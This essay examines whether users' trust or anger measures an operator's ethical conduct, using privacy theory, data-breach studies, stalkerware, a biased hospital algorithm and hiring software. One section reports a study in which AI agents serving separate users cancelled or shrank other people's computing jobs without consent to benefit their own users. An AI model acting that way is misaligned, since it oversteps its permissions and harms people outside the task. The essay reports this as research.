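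Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most philosophers have ignored the second half of that phrase. A climber whose partner drops the rope will feel let down but not betrayed. A getaway driver who fails to bring the car lets the other bank robbers down, whereas one who tells the police betrays them. On this view, betrayal is a breach of loyalty, which involves taking someone else's side.

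Strava was more like the partner who drops the rope, since it was careless but did not side with anyone against the soldiers. A carmaker that sells driving records to insurers is more like the driver who goes to the police, because it helps another party whose interests may conflict with the customer's. However, it is doubtful that companies owe their customers this kind of loyalty. A feeling of betrayal can arise even where nobody promised loyalty, as in the paper's example of a man who feels he has betrayed his usual barber by going to a rival. A user may likewise mistakenly feel betrayed when a free app starts to charge.

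The climbing example also shows why betrayal is a poor measure of harm. A climber who is let down may die, while a friend's betrayal of a secret may do no harm if the person who hears it soon forgets. The accounts based on good will, obligation and loyalty all concern how one party treated another, and none requires a loss. A fully justified sense of betrayal is therefore evidence of a wrong, but it does not establish whether anyone was harmed.

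### Norms for the flow of information

Users who feel betrayed cannot always say what the operator should have done instead. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) offers a way to work this out. Nissenbaum's theory, contextual integrity, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy or control. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the social setting where people share the information, such as medicine, friendship or commerce.

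Each norm specifies the actors (whom the information is about, who sends it and who receives it), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass. In Nissenbaum's example, a mortgage applicant signs a waiver so that her bank can obtain her credit report. The credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the transmission principle is her signed permission. The bureau would break the norm if it sent the report to her employer, or to the bank without the waiver.

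According to Nissenbaum, a practice that people meet with surprise and indignation has probably broken such a norm. AOL had apparently assumed that its users cared mainly about their names. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised AOL for playing down the release by saying that it had linked no personally identifiable data to the accounts, even though AOL admitted that searches can contain such data. Arnold complained more broadly that "nobody should have found this all out." AOL had changed the recipient of the searches from a search engine to anyone with an internet connection, and removing the names did not make that appropriate.

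She was shocked that AOL had saved her searches at all, although it routinely kept a record of every user's searches for a month. The release revealed an expectation that AOL had missed and that its routine storage had already been violating. She had not complained because she did not know about the storage.

An operator can also use the theory before users object, by asking which part of an information flow a new product will change. Strava would have found that its product changed the recipients. Soldiers had shared their runs with a fitness company, and perhaps with other athletes, but the product would also share the combined pattern of those runs with hostile armies.

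Nissenbaum thinks breaking a norm is sometimes justified, since new technology often improves on old habits. She compares the old flow of information with the new one in three respects: the interests of the people affected, general values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting. AOL's release might have advanced research, but the users bore the risk without any say in it. The release also threatened the purpose of a search engine, since someone who fears exposure may stop searching for her symptoms. Nissenbaum points out that patients may similarly avoid diagnosis if too many people can see their medical records.

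The theory fits Facebook's experiment less well, although one could say that Facebook interfered with the flow of posts between friends by holding some back because of their emotional content. People mainly objected that the company had tried to manipulate their moods, which would have been just as objectionable if it had required no personal information.

### Unjust and worn-down expectations

Some expectations do not deserve to be met. If a family location-sharing app adds a way to hide visits to a domestic violence shelter, a man who has been tracking his wife may feel betrayed when he discovers that she has used it, because he expected to see everywhere she went. The company has defied a norm of his household but has not wronged him. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the legal scholar Diamantis cites a related criticism by Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that norm-based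 analysis can overlook the particular privacy needs of vulnerable people.

Nissenbaum can answer that her comparison of interests and values would favour the wife. That seems right, but then the comparison decides the case, and the husband's anger shows only what he had expected.

Expectations can also wear down. Diamantis worries that if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal test, companies could keep bringing back a disputed practice in slightly different forms until one survived in court. That practice could then become part of normal life, leaving the theory few grounds for challenging it. Companies would also dispute which setting their services belong to. Supporters of the theory compare a search engine to a public library, which should keep its readers' records private, but Google would probably call its users consumers of its services or a product for its advertisers.

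Nissenbaum recognises part of this danger. She rejects the idea that a company's business model should define the context, because the company could then write its own rules. She also judges practices against wider values, so she could condemn a practice that everyone has come to expect. Diamantis replies that values such as freedom, efficiency and security are so many and so disputed that a judge could justify almost any result, and that companies with money and patience would usually benefit. He concedes that every other theory of privacy may be worse.

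His objection concerns judges, but lowered expectations are a problem for anyone who measures harm by anger. Suppose that 60% of owners feel betrayed when they first learn that their televisions record their conversations, and that ten years later only 15% do. If the company makes the same recordings and uses them in the same way, the harm has not fallen by three quarters. The drop alone doesn't show whether owners have stopped expecting anything better or have thought about the practice and decided that it is acceptable, as most people have with caller ID, which many once saw as an invasion of the caller's privacy.

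### What users' anger leaves unmeasured

When users are angry to discover a breach, their anger is good evidence that they expected something else. If they have the facts right, it also shows that the operator had power over something they cared about and used it contrary to that expectation. This is useful to know because the operator may not have realised what users expected, and users may have been unaware that the operator had such power. Their anger does not show whether the expectation was reasonable.

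The amount of anger is a poor measure of the harm, because it depends so much on what people hear. Duenas-Cid and Calzati (2023), in *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies*, cite research suggesting that a few well-chosen pieces of information can create distrust. Familiar companies also attract more attention. Nissenbaum observes that ordinary users mostly notice the practices of companies they deal with directly, such as Google and Amazon, while better-informed critics also worry about data brokers and advertising networks that most people never see.

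Counting the people who feel betrayed can be a misleading way to measure harm, as an invented example shows. A famous fitness company accidentally publishes the daily step counts of a million users. Nobody suffers any loss, but 600,000 of them feel betrayed. An obscure lender unfairly refuses 1,000 applicants, who each pay $3,000 more to borrow elsewhere. Ten of them find out why they were refused and feel betrayed. By this measure, the fitness company's error would be 60,000 times as serious as the lender's conduct, which cost its applicants $3 million.

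Anger is no better a guide to how harm is distributed. Among the people whose searches AOL published, one had looked for two pop songs, another for "depression and medical leave", and a third for "fear that spouse contemplating cheating". AOL had breached the trust of all three in the same way, but the release was far more dangerous for some than for others. The people in most danger may not have complained, since a complaint could have drawn attention to their searches. AOL may also not have known whom to warn, because the research system the records came from did not store users' screen names.

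## What users do after a breach

Unlike AOL, which may not have known whom to warn, Facebook could identify the users affected by its Cambridge Analytica scandal. In April 2018 it placed a notice at the top of users' feeds, linking to a page showing whether they were affected. Researchers could therefore compare affected users with those who had only heard about the scandal. If trust depends on a company's conduct, users should lose trust when the company wrongs them and regain it when the company corrects the wrong.

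### How Cambridge Analytica got the data

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology professor at the University of Cambridge, offered a personality quiz through a Facebook app called This Is Your Digital Life. About 270,000 people installed it and gave it access to their profiles. The app also collected their friends' names, birthdays, cities and page likes, bringing the total to 87 million records. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which built personality profiles for political advertising in the United States and Britain.

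Facebook's rules at the time let apps collect data about users' friends, so nobody had to break into its systems. Grewal (2018), a Facebook lawyer, denied in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* that this was a data breach, writing that "no systems were infiltrated" and that everyone involved had consented. Only the people who had installed the app had consented, since their friends had at most a privacy setting that allowed the collection.

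In Facebook's view, Kogan had broken its rules by passing the data on. The company learned of this in 2015, removed his app and demanded that everyone who held the data certify that they had destroyed it. It did not tell its users, who found out in March 2018 after a whistleblower went to the press.

### Trust collapsed, but most people stayed

The Ponemon Institute had been asking Americans since 2011 whether they believed Facebook was committed to protecting their personal information. Lee (2018), in *Survey finds public trust in Facebook plummeted after Cambridge Analytical scandal*, reports that 67% believed it in 2011 and only 27% after the scandal broke. The figure for 2017 was 79%, according to Fox News. It was 28% after Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before Congress.

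The fall in trust was reasonable, because people had learned that Facebook's rules exposed them to their friends' choice of apps and that the company had kept quiet about the result. Business Insider's *Trust in Facebook has spectacularly nosedived after its enormous data breach* reports that respondents were upset that it had not owned up in 2015. But Facebook already knew about the misuse when the 79% was recorded, so trust fell in response to a real wrong more than two years late. Larry Ponemon, the institute's chairman, attributed the earlier high scores to the time people spent on Facebook. If he was right, those scores were never much evidence about privacy.

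People's use of Facebook changed far less. Lee reports that 45% of users in the Ponemon survey thought the scandal was unlikely to change how they used Facebook, and 15% said it would have no impact. In another survey that spring, 9% said they had deleted their accounts, according to Big Think's *Survey reveals how many Americans have joined the #DeleteFacebook movement*. Consumer Reports, which ran surveys in May 2018 and January 2019, found that one account holder in ten had stopped using Facebook after this scandal or a later one. More than seven in ten had altered their behaviour online, including many who kept using Facebook. One woman said she always threatened to delete her account but never did, because Facebook was the easiest way to see what her relatives were up to.

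Trust showed no sign of recovering that year. In a November poll for Fortune (2018), 22% of Americans trusted Facebook with their personal information, compared with 49% for Amazon and about 40% each for Google, Microsoft and Apple. The question differed from Ponemon's, so the two figures do not show a trend.

### Actual victims and other users

In *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2025) used Facebook's notices to identify victims. They surveyed American users on 7 and 8 April 2018, just before the notices went out, and again in late April, after asking each person to open Facebook's notice page and report what it said. Of the 380 people who completed both surveys, 104 were victims. In November, 183 of the 380 answered a third survey, including 52 victims.

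The researchers compared changes rather than levels, because victims tended to have more Facebook friends and might differ in other ways. On a seven-point scale, victims' trust fell by 0.22 points between the two April surveys, while other users' trust rose by 0.01. Learning that one was a victim therefore lowered trust by an estimated 0.23 points. The table gives the same calculation for all six measures. Its last column compares November with early April, using only the people who answered all three surveys.

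| Change among victims, relative to other users | Late April | November |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to keep using Facebook | −0.24 | +0.36 |
| Trust in Facebook | −0.23 | +0.11 |
| Belief that Facebook had broken its unwritten obligations | +0.58 | +0.31 |
| Feelings of violation, such as anger | +0.41 | +0.10 |
| Sense of connection to others on Facebook | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Anxiety about using Facebook | +0.16 | −0.08 |

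The April differences were mostly small, but all except the one for anxiety were statistically significant. None of the November differences were significant. Part of the April gap arose because other users' belief that Facebook had broken its obligations fell by 0.46 points in under three weeks, while the victims' belief rose by only 0.12.

Victims' willingness to keep using Facebook did not fall in proportion to how badly it had treated them. Seventy-seven of them had never logged into the quiz app, so a friend had exposed them without their agreement. They had the stronger complaint, and their trust did fall, but the notice had no clear effect on their willingness to keep using Facebook. The drop in willingness came mainly from the 27 victims who had logged in themselves and had technically consented, though that is a very small group.

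*Study Shows How Facebook Users Affected by Data Breaches Reacted* (2026), a University of Mannheim press release about the research, says that victims' attitudes had almost returned to their original levels by November. The study first measured those levels three weeks into the scandal, when average trust was 3.64, already below the middle of the scale. Victims who returned to that level trusted Facebook about as little as everyone else had at that time. The study has no measurement from before March 2018, so it cannot show whether anyone's trust recovered fully.

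The November figures are also consistent with a lasting grievance among victims. The gap between victims and other users in how strongly they believed Facebook had broken its obligations was still about half its April size, but with only 52 victims the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Other users seem to have become less upset, as this belief had weakened by 0.54 points since early April, but their trust had not risen at all.

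### Avoiding danger without punishing the company

Purchase and payment records show what customers do after a breach, which can differ from what they say they do. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) studied a breach at an Indian food-delivery platform that exposed names, email addresses and passwords, but no payment details. Digital payments immediately fell by about 9% relative to cash, but the difference disappeared within three months. Few customers left. Those who mostly paid digitally temporarily switched to cash, but were less likely to leave than others. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

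A customer who pays cash for her dinner reduces her own risk but still gives the platform her business. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) found something similar at a retailer with several sales channels. Customers whose data was exposed cut their spending compared with other customers, by 32% according to Schlackl and colleagues, which is a much larger reaction than any in the Facebook surveys. But customers also moved from the breached channel to the retailer's other channels, which would have made little sense if they had been responding mainly to the retailer's carelessness.

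Trust can also fall when nothing has gone wrong. *Data Privacy* (Martin, Borah and Palmatier, 2017) found that a company's access to personal data was enough to lower people's trust in it. Schlackl and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people feel vulnerable when companies have access to their data, and feel worse when they hear of a breach. The vulnerability is real, but a pharmacy, for example, needs to know its customers' prescriptions and does not wrong them by knowing. *Customer Privacy Journey* (Chisam, Moffett and Martin, 2025) cites the same work in saying that a breach at one company may erode trust in others, even though their conduct has not changed.

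Customers may judge a breach less harshly when it threatens them. Schlackl and Pethig (2024), in *Wait, Is This Dangerous For Me?*, asked 95 Americans to name their mobile phone provider. Some then read that this provider had suffered a breach of customer data, while others read the same about a rival. People who read about a breach at their own provider rated their trust in it at 4.17 out of 7, barely below the 4.41 given by a comparison group that read about no breach. Those who read about a rival's breach rated the rival at 3.06. They also reported stronger feelings of violation, although the breach could not have affected their data. They may already have disliked the rival, which this small pilot experiment did not check.

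### Five explanations for the fading

In studies that followed customers over time, the reactions mostly faded within a few months. There are at least five possible explanations, and several may apply to the same person.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Renewed confidence**: the company has put things right | Trust returns at companies that fix the fault and stays low at the rest | Inspect the companies, then compare their customers' trust |
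| **Small losses**: the breach cost most people nothing they noticed | Victims of fraud or exposure react for longer than other victims | Follow victims with and without losses |
| **Costs of leaving**: people would lose contacts, photos or convenience | People stay while they distrust the company, and go when leaving gets easier | See who goes when users can take their contacts and photos to a rival |
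| **Resignation**: people expect no better anywhere | Trust in the whole industry falls, and people stop protecting themselves | Ask about rival companies, and record who still changes passwords |
| **Forgetting**: the breach drops out of the news and out of mind | Reactions fade with the coverage, and a reminder revives them | Remind a randomly chosen half of the victims |

Renewed confidence is the least supported explanation for why users' reactions fade. In July 2024 the American phone company AT&T announced a breach that affected nearly 110 million customers. Chisam and colleagues followed a daily poll that scores a company by the share of customers who would recommend it minus the share who would tell others to avoid it. AT&T's score fell by about 20 points relative to its competitors' and began to recover within about four weeks, although the company had made no notable effort to make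 amends beyond announcing the breach. Facebook restricted apps' access to data after its scandal, so some users may have had good reason to feel reassured. But the victims' reactions faded even though they received no compensation at the time.

A company can also win back goodwill without repaying anyone. The University of Arkansas' *After a Data Breach, How Should Companies Respond?* recommends a quick acknowledgement and an apology, and adds that companies can save money by forgoing compensation that has little impact on customers' attitudes. However, Schlackl and colleagues cite a study of Sony's 2011 breach which found that compensation helped when it met customers' expectations. An apology takes little effort, so trust that returns after one is weak evidence that the company has become more careful.

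Small losses better explain the food-delivery case, where the breach exposed no payment details. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that for these customers the convenience of digital payment outweighed the risk. Small losses are a weaker explanation for the breach that Turjeman and Feinberg studied in *When the Data Are Out*, at a website for people seeking extramarital affairs, where exposure could end a marriage. According to Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019), users searched and sent messages less and became more likely to delete their photos, though Schlackl and colleagues describe the drop in searching and messaging as slight. Deleting photos while staying on the site suggests that people still saw a danger but wanted the service anyway.

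In a second study, Schlackl and colleagues tested how the difficulty of leaving a service affects users' reactions to a breach. They asked 653 people to imagine belonging to a social network called SocialNet, which then notified them of a breach. Some participants read that they had posted a lot on SocialNet and that most of their friends used only that network, which would make leaving hard. Others read that they had posted little and that their friends were spread over several networks. After the breach, the first group trusted SocialNet 0.45 points more on the seven-point scale, was much more willing to keep using it, and reported more inner conflict.

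The researchers attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's attitudes. Someone who cannot easily leave a network she resents can ease the discomfort by resenting it less. If so, a company could earn a higher trust score after a breach just by being hard to leave. However, the experiment did not measure trust before the breach, and a network full of one's friends may simply sound more likeable.

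The difficulty of leaving did not explain the fading, though. When participants answered again three or ten days later, feelings of violation had eased only among those who could leave easily, and trust had not risen in either group. Schlackl and colleagues suggest that people who notice themselves still using a service conclude that they cannot mind very much. That is hard to test with a network nobody can use, and they acknowledge having no data on behaviour. The food-delivery customers also fit this explanation poorly, since they went back to digital payment although they had already been paying cash on the same platform.

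Chisam and colleagues surveyed AT&T customers three times after the breach and found evidence of resignation. Two months on, one customer wrote that "My data has been breached too many times to count", and another called the situation hopeless. In the same survey, 83% matched fatigue, meaning exhaustion or cynicism about privacy, with how they felt by then. That figure probably overstates how common fatigue was, because the task offered only three feelings (vulnerability, violation and fatigue) to match with three moments, so people who had regained their confidence had no way to say so. About a third of the original participants had also dropped out. The customers' own comments are better evidence, and they suggest that people can stop complaining because they no longer expect anything.

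If customers had instead forgotten the breach, a reminder should bring their anger back. AT&T's score fell by about 19 points in November, when police arrested the hackers and the breach returned to the news. The arrests were good news for customers and did not make the company's earlier conduct any worse. Chisam and colleagues see the fall as a sign of hidden fatigue that had been building up, but it fits forgetting at least as well. The fall is only just statistically significant, and the score is a noisy measure. It had risen by 36 points in August, perhaps because of unrelated news about union negotiations and a business deal. Google searches for the breach had tapered off after about four weeks, roughly when the score began to recover. A hotel company's revenue also dipped for only about two months after a breach of more than 380 million customer records, and Dominik Molitor, in an abstract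 on the Stevens Institute of Technology website, suggests limited attention as a possible reason.

None of these studies tests all five explanations together. A study that did would need a record of what the company repaired, a measure of users' trust before the breach, and answers from both users who left and users who stayed.

### Forgiveness and repair

Janakiraman and colleagues call the retailer's most regular customers "more forgiving" because the breach had less effect on them, but sales records can't show forgiveness. To forgive a company, a customer has to think that it wronged her and then let go of her resentment. A regular customer may have kept buying because the shop is the nearest one, because she never blamed it for the breach, or because she needs what it sells even though she is still angry. Customers whose data was safe also can't forgive the retailer on behalf of those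 whose data was exposed.

Continued use is equally weak evidence of repair, because under all five explanations many people will stay, and only one of them, renewed confidence, is related to repair. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of companies that repair the fault behind a breach keep most of their users, and that 80% of companies that don't repair it do too. Someone who thought repair was 50% likely should, on learning that a company kept most of its users, raise that probability to only 90/170, or about 53%.

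In *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches*, Sabherwal (2026) draws a similar lesson from the Facebook study, which he co-authored. He warns managers that users who stay may do so because switching is difficult, and he thinks regulation may be needed because customers do so little to punish companies.

Facebook's attempt to repair the breach failed before its users knew there was anything to forgive. From 2015, the company relied on certificates from Kogan and Cambridge Analytica stating that they had destroyed the data, and users carried on as usual for more than two years. In March 2018, Grewal wrote that Facebook had received reports that some of the data still existed.

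## Whose trust is counted

Facebook's users went on trusting it because they did not know what had happened to their data. But even if users knew exactly how an operator treated them, were unaffected by flattery and habit, and had their trust measured without error, a survey of that trust would not show whether the operator behaves ethically. Users trust an operator to do something for them, but it owes ethical conduct to everyone its product affects.

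A landlord may trust a screening service to find tenants who pay their rent on time. Suppose the service does this well, but also rejects anyone who has ever complained to the authorities about damp. The landlord's trust is well-grounded, and learning about the method might even increase it. But the service still wrongs the people it rejects for complaining, who are not its customers.

Baier criticises philosophers who assume that trust is good in itself. She asks what "a trust-tied community without justice" is "but a group of mutual blackmailers and exploiters". She points out that slaveowners trusted slaves to cook for them, and that men trusted women to bring up sons who would in turn rule over women. This trust was often well placed, and the injustice depended on it.

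In Baier's examples, the people who suffer are inside the trust relationship. Data-driven systems often wrong people outside it, and her account handles these cases less well. She admits that the moral test she proposes for trust has a defect because it covers only two parties at a time and leaves out the network around them.

### Software that serves the stalker

Stalkerware lets one person secretly monitor another's phone. Bryan Fleming sold a stalkerware product called pcTattletale from at least 2017. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes how he advertised it as a way to catch a cheating partner and promised that the partner would not be able to see it. One customer worried that the purchase would show up on a boyfriend's credit card receipt. Fleming replied that it could appear as a "generic computer scan". When an undercover agent posed as a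 woman trying to install the software on her boyfriend's phone, he offered to help.

Fleming's buyers saw this as attentive service, but it seriously wronged the people they watched, because the software recorded video of everything those people did on their devices. He pleaded guilty in January 2026, in the first successful American prosecution of a stalkerware operator since 2014. A judge later sentenced him to supervised release and a $5,000 fine, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*.

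Real stalkerware companies have failed their buyers too. The FTC (2021) alleged that a similar company, SpyFone, sent buyers' passwords unencrypted over the internet. After a hacker obtained the personal data of about 2,200 people, SpyFone promised buyers that it would investigate with an outside security firm, but it did not follow through. A breach at pcTattletale in 2024 exposed the data of more than 138,000 customers, and the company closed. Buyers had good reason to distrust these companies, but that reason had little to do with the main wrong.

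Some improvements that earn users' trust in a surveillance app also make it more harmful. A company that encrypted its data and kept every promise to its customers would have deserved their trust far more than SpyFone did. The people under surveillance would have been safer from hackers but not from their stalkers, and a better-hidden app might have let the stalkers watch them for longer.

Stalkerware is an extreme case because the wrong is what the customer pays for. Some users do care about strangers and would stop trusting a company that mistreated them, which is a point in the proxy's favour. But they would first have to find out, and users usually know even less about how a company treats strangers than about how it treats its users. They would also have to mind enough to give up something useful, and Fleming's customers bought the software knowing exactly what it did to other people.

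### Hospitals and their patients

Operators that wrong outsiders usually do so unintentionally. American health systems use software to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

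At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, although the software did not use race as an input.

This happened because the developer had trained the software to predict how much patients would cost, although hospitals wanted to know who would be ill. Its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill the Black patients were.

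To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took the White patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The users of this software were health systems. A hospital had good grounds to trust the score to forecast spending, but not to find the sickest patients. It would have had trouble noticing this failure because the spending forecasts stayed accurate. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* observes that the people who use medical algorithms, including clinicians, often don't notice bias in them.

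Doctors could correct the score, since they saw further information about each patient they reviewed, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Had the hospital chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

Cost was a proxy for illness, just as user trust can be a proxy for ethical conduct. Sicker people cost more to treat on average, so cost looked like a good proxy by some ordinary measures of accuracy, but its errors disadvantaged Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions of the software that differed only in what they predicted, and all three performed reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the software predicted total cost, 21.0%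 when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

Optum, the company behind the software, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the state's regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

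Federal rules that followed in 2024 prohibit discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* explains that these can include any method, automated or not, that a health provider uses to support clinical decisions. Providers had to comply by May 2025. That October, a court struck down the wider rule's extension to gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the ruling left the rest in force. It is less certain how far the government will enforce the rules. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* mentions changed priorities, a departmental reorganisation and the removal of online guidance.

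### Employers and job applicants

The users of hiring software are also institutions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using software from the American company Workday turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday for discrimination, which it denies. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. The judge did not rule on whether the software discriminates.

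Employers' trust would be poor evidence that hiring software treats applicants fairly, even if every employer were honest and well informed about its own staff. An employer meets only the applicants who reach the interview. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 applicants would be excellent, that 20 of these are over 40, and that the software discards all 20. The employer can still fill its ten interviews from the 30 excellent applicants who remain, so it has every reason to be pleased with the software. The 20 who were discarded may never learn why they heard nothing.

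### When every user has an agent

A system can also serve one user at another's expense. This may become more common as people delegate tasks to AI agents, which increasingly encounter other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which one agent served everyone. In its 77 scenarios, users shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar. The table gives average results for two models when the separate agents could message each other.

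| What the users shared | Measure of success | Claude Opus 5: one agent | Claude Opus 5: separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent | Claude Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
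| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Some agents helped their own users by interfering with other people's work. When agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A researcher might therefore be happy with an agent that had cancelled a colleague's job, and the group's total might look good, but the colleague would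 still have reason to complain.

Most failures were less aggressive. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents did something at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. In the food orders and bookings, an agent often paid before reading a message that contained the special request. These coordination failures often hurt the agents' own users.

Paliskara and colleagues simulated the users and did not measure anyone's trust. They also used an AI judge to decide whether an agent had obtained consent, and did not check its verdicts against human ones. Separate agents do not necessarily do worse than a single agent. When the researchers told the clinic's agents to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending a call, success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the single-agent results.

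Still, the experiments show why rating each agent separately could miss a problem. A patient can judge whether her agent was polite and found her an appointment, but she cannot easily tell that someone with a more urgent need missed a deadline that morning, or that a different arrangement would have served them both.

### Averages and minorities

An average can hide differences in how users are treated. Suppose 88% of a bank's customers rate their trust in it at 6 out of 7, and the other 12%, who speak a minority language, rate it at 3. The average is 5.64. The bank then closes its helpline for the minority and spends the money on a better app for everybody else. The majority's rating rises to 6.2 and the minority's falls to 2, which brings the average to 5.70. The bank could then report that trust has improved.

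Reporting results by group would expose this, but researchers often don't do it. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review of software that supports surgical decisions, in which only five of 84 studies reported any analysis of equity. It also cites work by Paulus and Kent showing that good average performance does not establish that a model works for each subgroup.

A researcher must also decide which groups to compare. A system might treat women and older people fairly on average but fail older women. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the way they sorted patients into Black and White kept them from examining overlapping racial and ethnic identities. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) instead uses outcomes to find pockets of people for whom a model's predictions go wrong. One of its test cases is an artificial dataset that Obermeyer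 and colleagues generated from their patients' records.

Measuring trust separately for each group works only when people know how the system treats them. The bank's customers would notice the loss of a helpline. A Black patient who missed out on a place in the care programme would not have known that a healthier White patient had received one, so her trust in the hospital might not have changed.

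### People who get what they want

People's judgments of fairness also depend on whether the decision favours them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about an algorithm that awarded a valuable qualification. Workers who read that the algorithm had decided in their favour rated it as fairer than those who read that it had decided against them. This difference was larger than the effect of describing the algorithm as very biased against particular groups.

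Whose trust is counted matters when comparing operators. Suppose two lenders treat applicants equally fairly, but one approves 80% of them and the other, which makes riskier loans, approves 40%. Suppose also that successful applicants rate a lender's fairness at 6 out of 7, and unsuccessful ones at 3. The first lender's average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3, or 5.4, and the second's is 4.2. The 1.2-point difference comes only from their approval rates. If the lenders surveyed just their borrowers, as companies that survey their customers tend to do, both would score 6, and so would a lender that unfairly rejected half its applicants.

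The outcome affects successful applicants' ratings as much as rejected applicants' ratings, so the latter should not be dismissed as mere resentment. Rejected applicants also have more reason to look closely at how the lender reached its decision. It would be fairer to consider the two groups separately and check whether the lender treated similar people within each group similarly.

### Distrust with a history

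Distrust can be reasonable even when a person has no complaint about the system in front of her. Obermeyer and colleagues note that Black patients have long trusted the American health-care system less, and that some studies trace this to Tuskegee, where government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Even if she doesn't think her own doctor is cruel, a Black patient today may reason that medical institutions have mistreated people like her and hidden it, and that she might not be able to tell if something similar happened again.

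That is good evidence for caution, and the risk scores case suggests that such caution had some basis. The evidence is weaker when an institution has changed in ways the patient can check, or when she distrusts people who have no connection to the original wrong.

Distrust may have lowered some patients' scores. People who distrust doctors may see them less often, so the health system spends less on them, and the software treated low spending as a sign of low need. Obermeyer and colleagues list trust as one possible reason for the gap in spending, along with poverty, poor transport and doctors' prejudices, but could not separate their effects. If distrust did contribute, some patients lost places in the programme because past mistreatment had taught them to distrust doctors.

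Reasonable distrust can also be hard to observe. Baier writes that people in a systematically unjust network usually have no choice but to leave what they care about within reach of people they distrust, and so act as if they trusted them. She adds that showing distrust may take fortitude. A welfare claimant surveyed by the office that pays her rent may think it wise to give high marks even if she distrusts the office.

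Yet distrust, like trust, can be justified and still be mistaken about a particular system. Imagine a hospital that adopts a corrected risk score, tests it carefully and gives places to the sickest patients whatever their race. Black patients who remember the old score may have good reason to distrust the new one, although it treats them fairly. Their distrust is evidence of what hospitals did before. The hospital should neither take it as evidence of a fault in the new score nor dismiss it as ignorance. It owes these patients results that they, or someone they trust, can check.

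Distrust can also have causes unrelated to anything an operator has done. Attitudes to a whole technology, for example, differ greatly between countries. In a poll that the public relations firm Edelman published in November 2025, 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States. Brazilians and Germans can use many of the same chatbots, so better treatment of Brazilian users is unlikely to explain the full 28-point gap between the two countries. News coverage, hopes for the economy and people's readiness to criticise may explain more of it. "AI" may also bring different products to mind in different places.

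An operator could misuse this point by blaming all distrust on culture or the press. Whether the operator is right depends on its own conduct, and neither the high figure nor the low one measures that.

### Asking everyone affected

Surveying everyone a system affects, instead of only its users, would often be an improvement. For example, people who live on a quiet street know about the traffic that a navigation app has sent past their homes, and a company that asked them would learn things that the app's drivers could not report. These residents also have a claim to be heard, because they live with the harms of a product they never chose.

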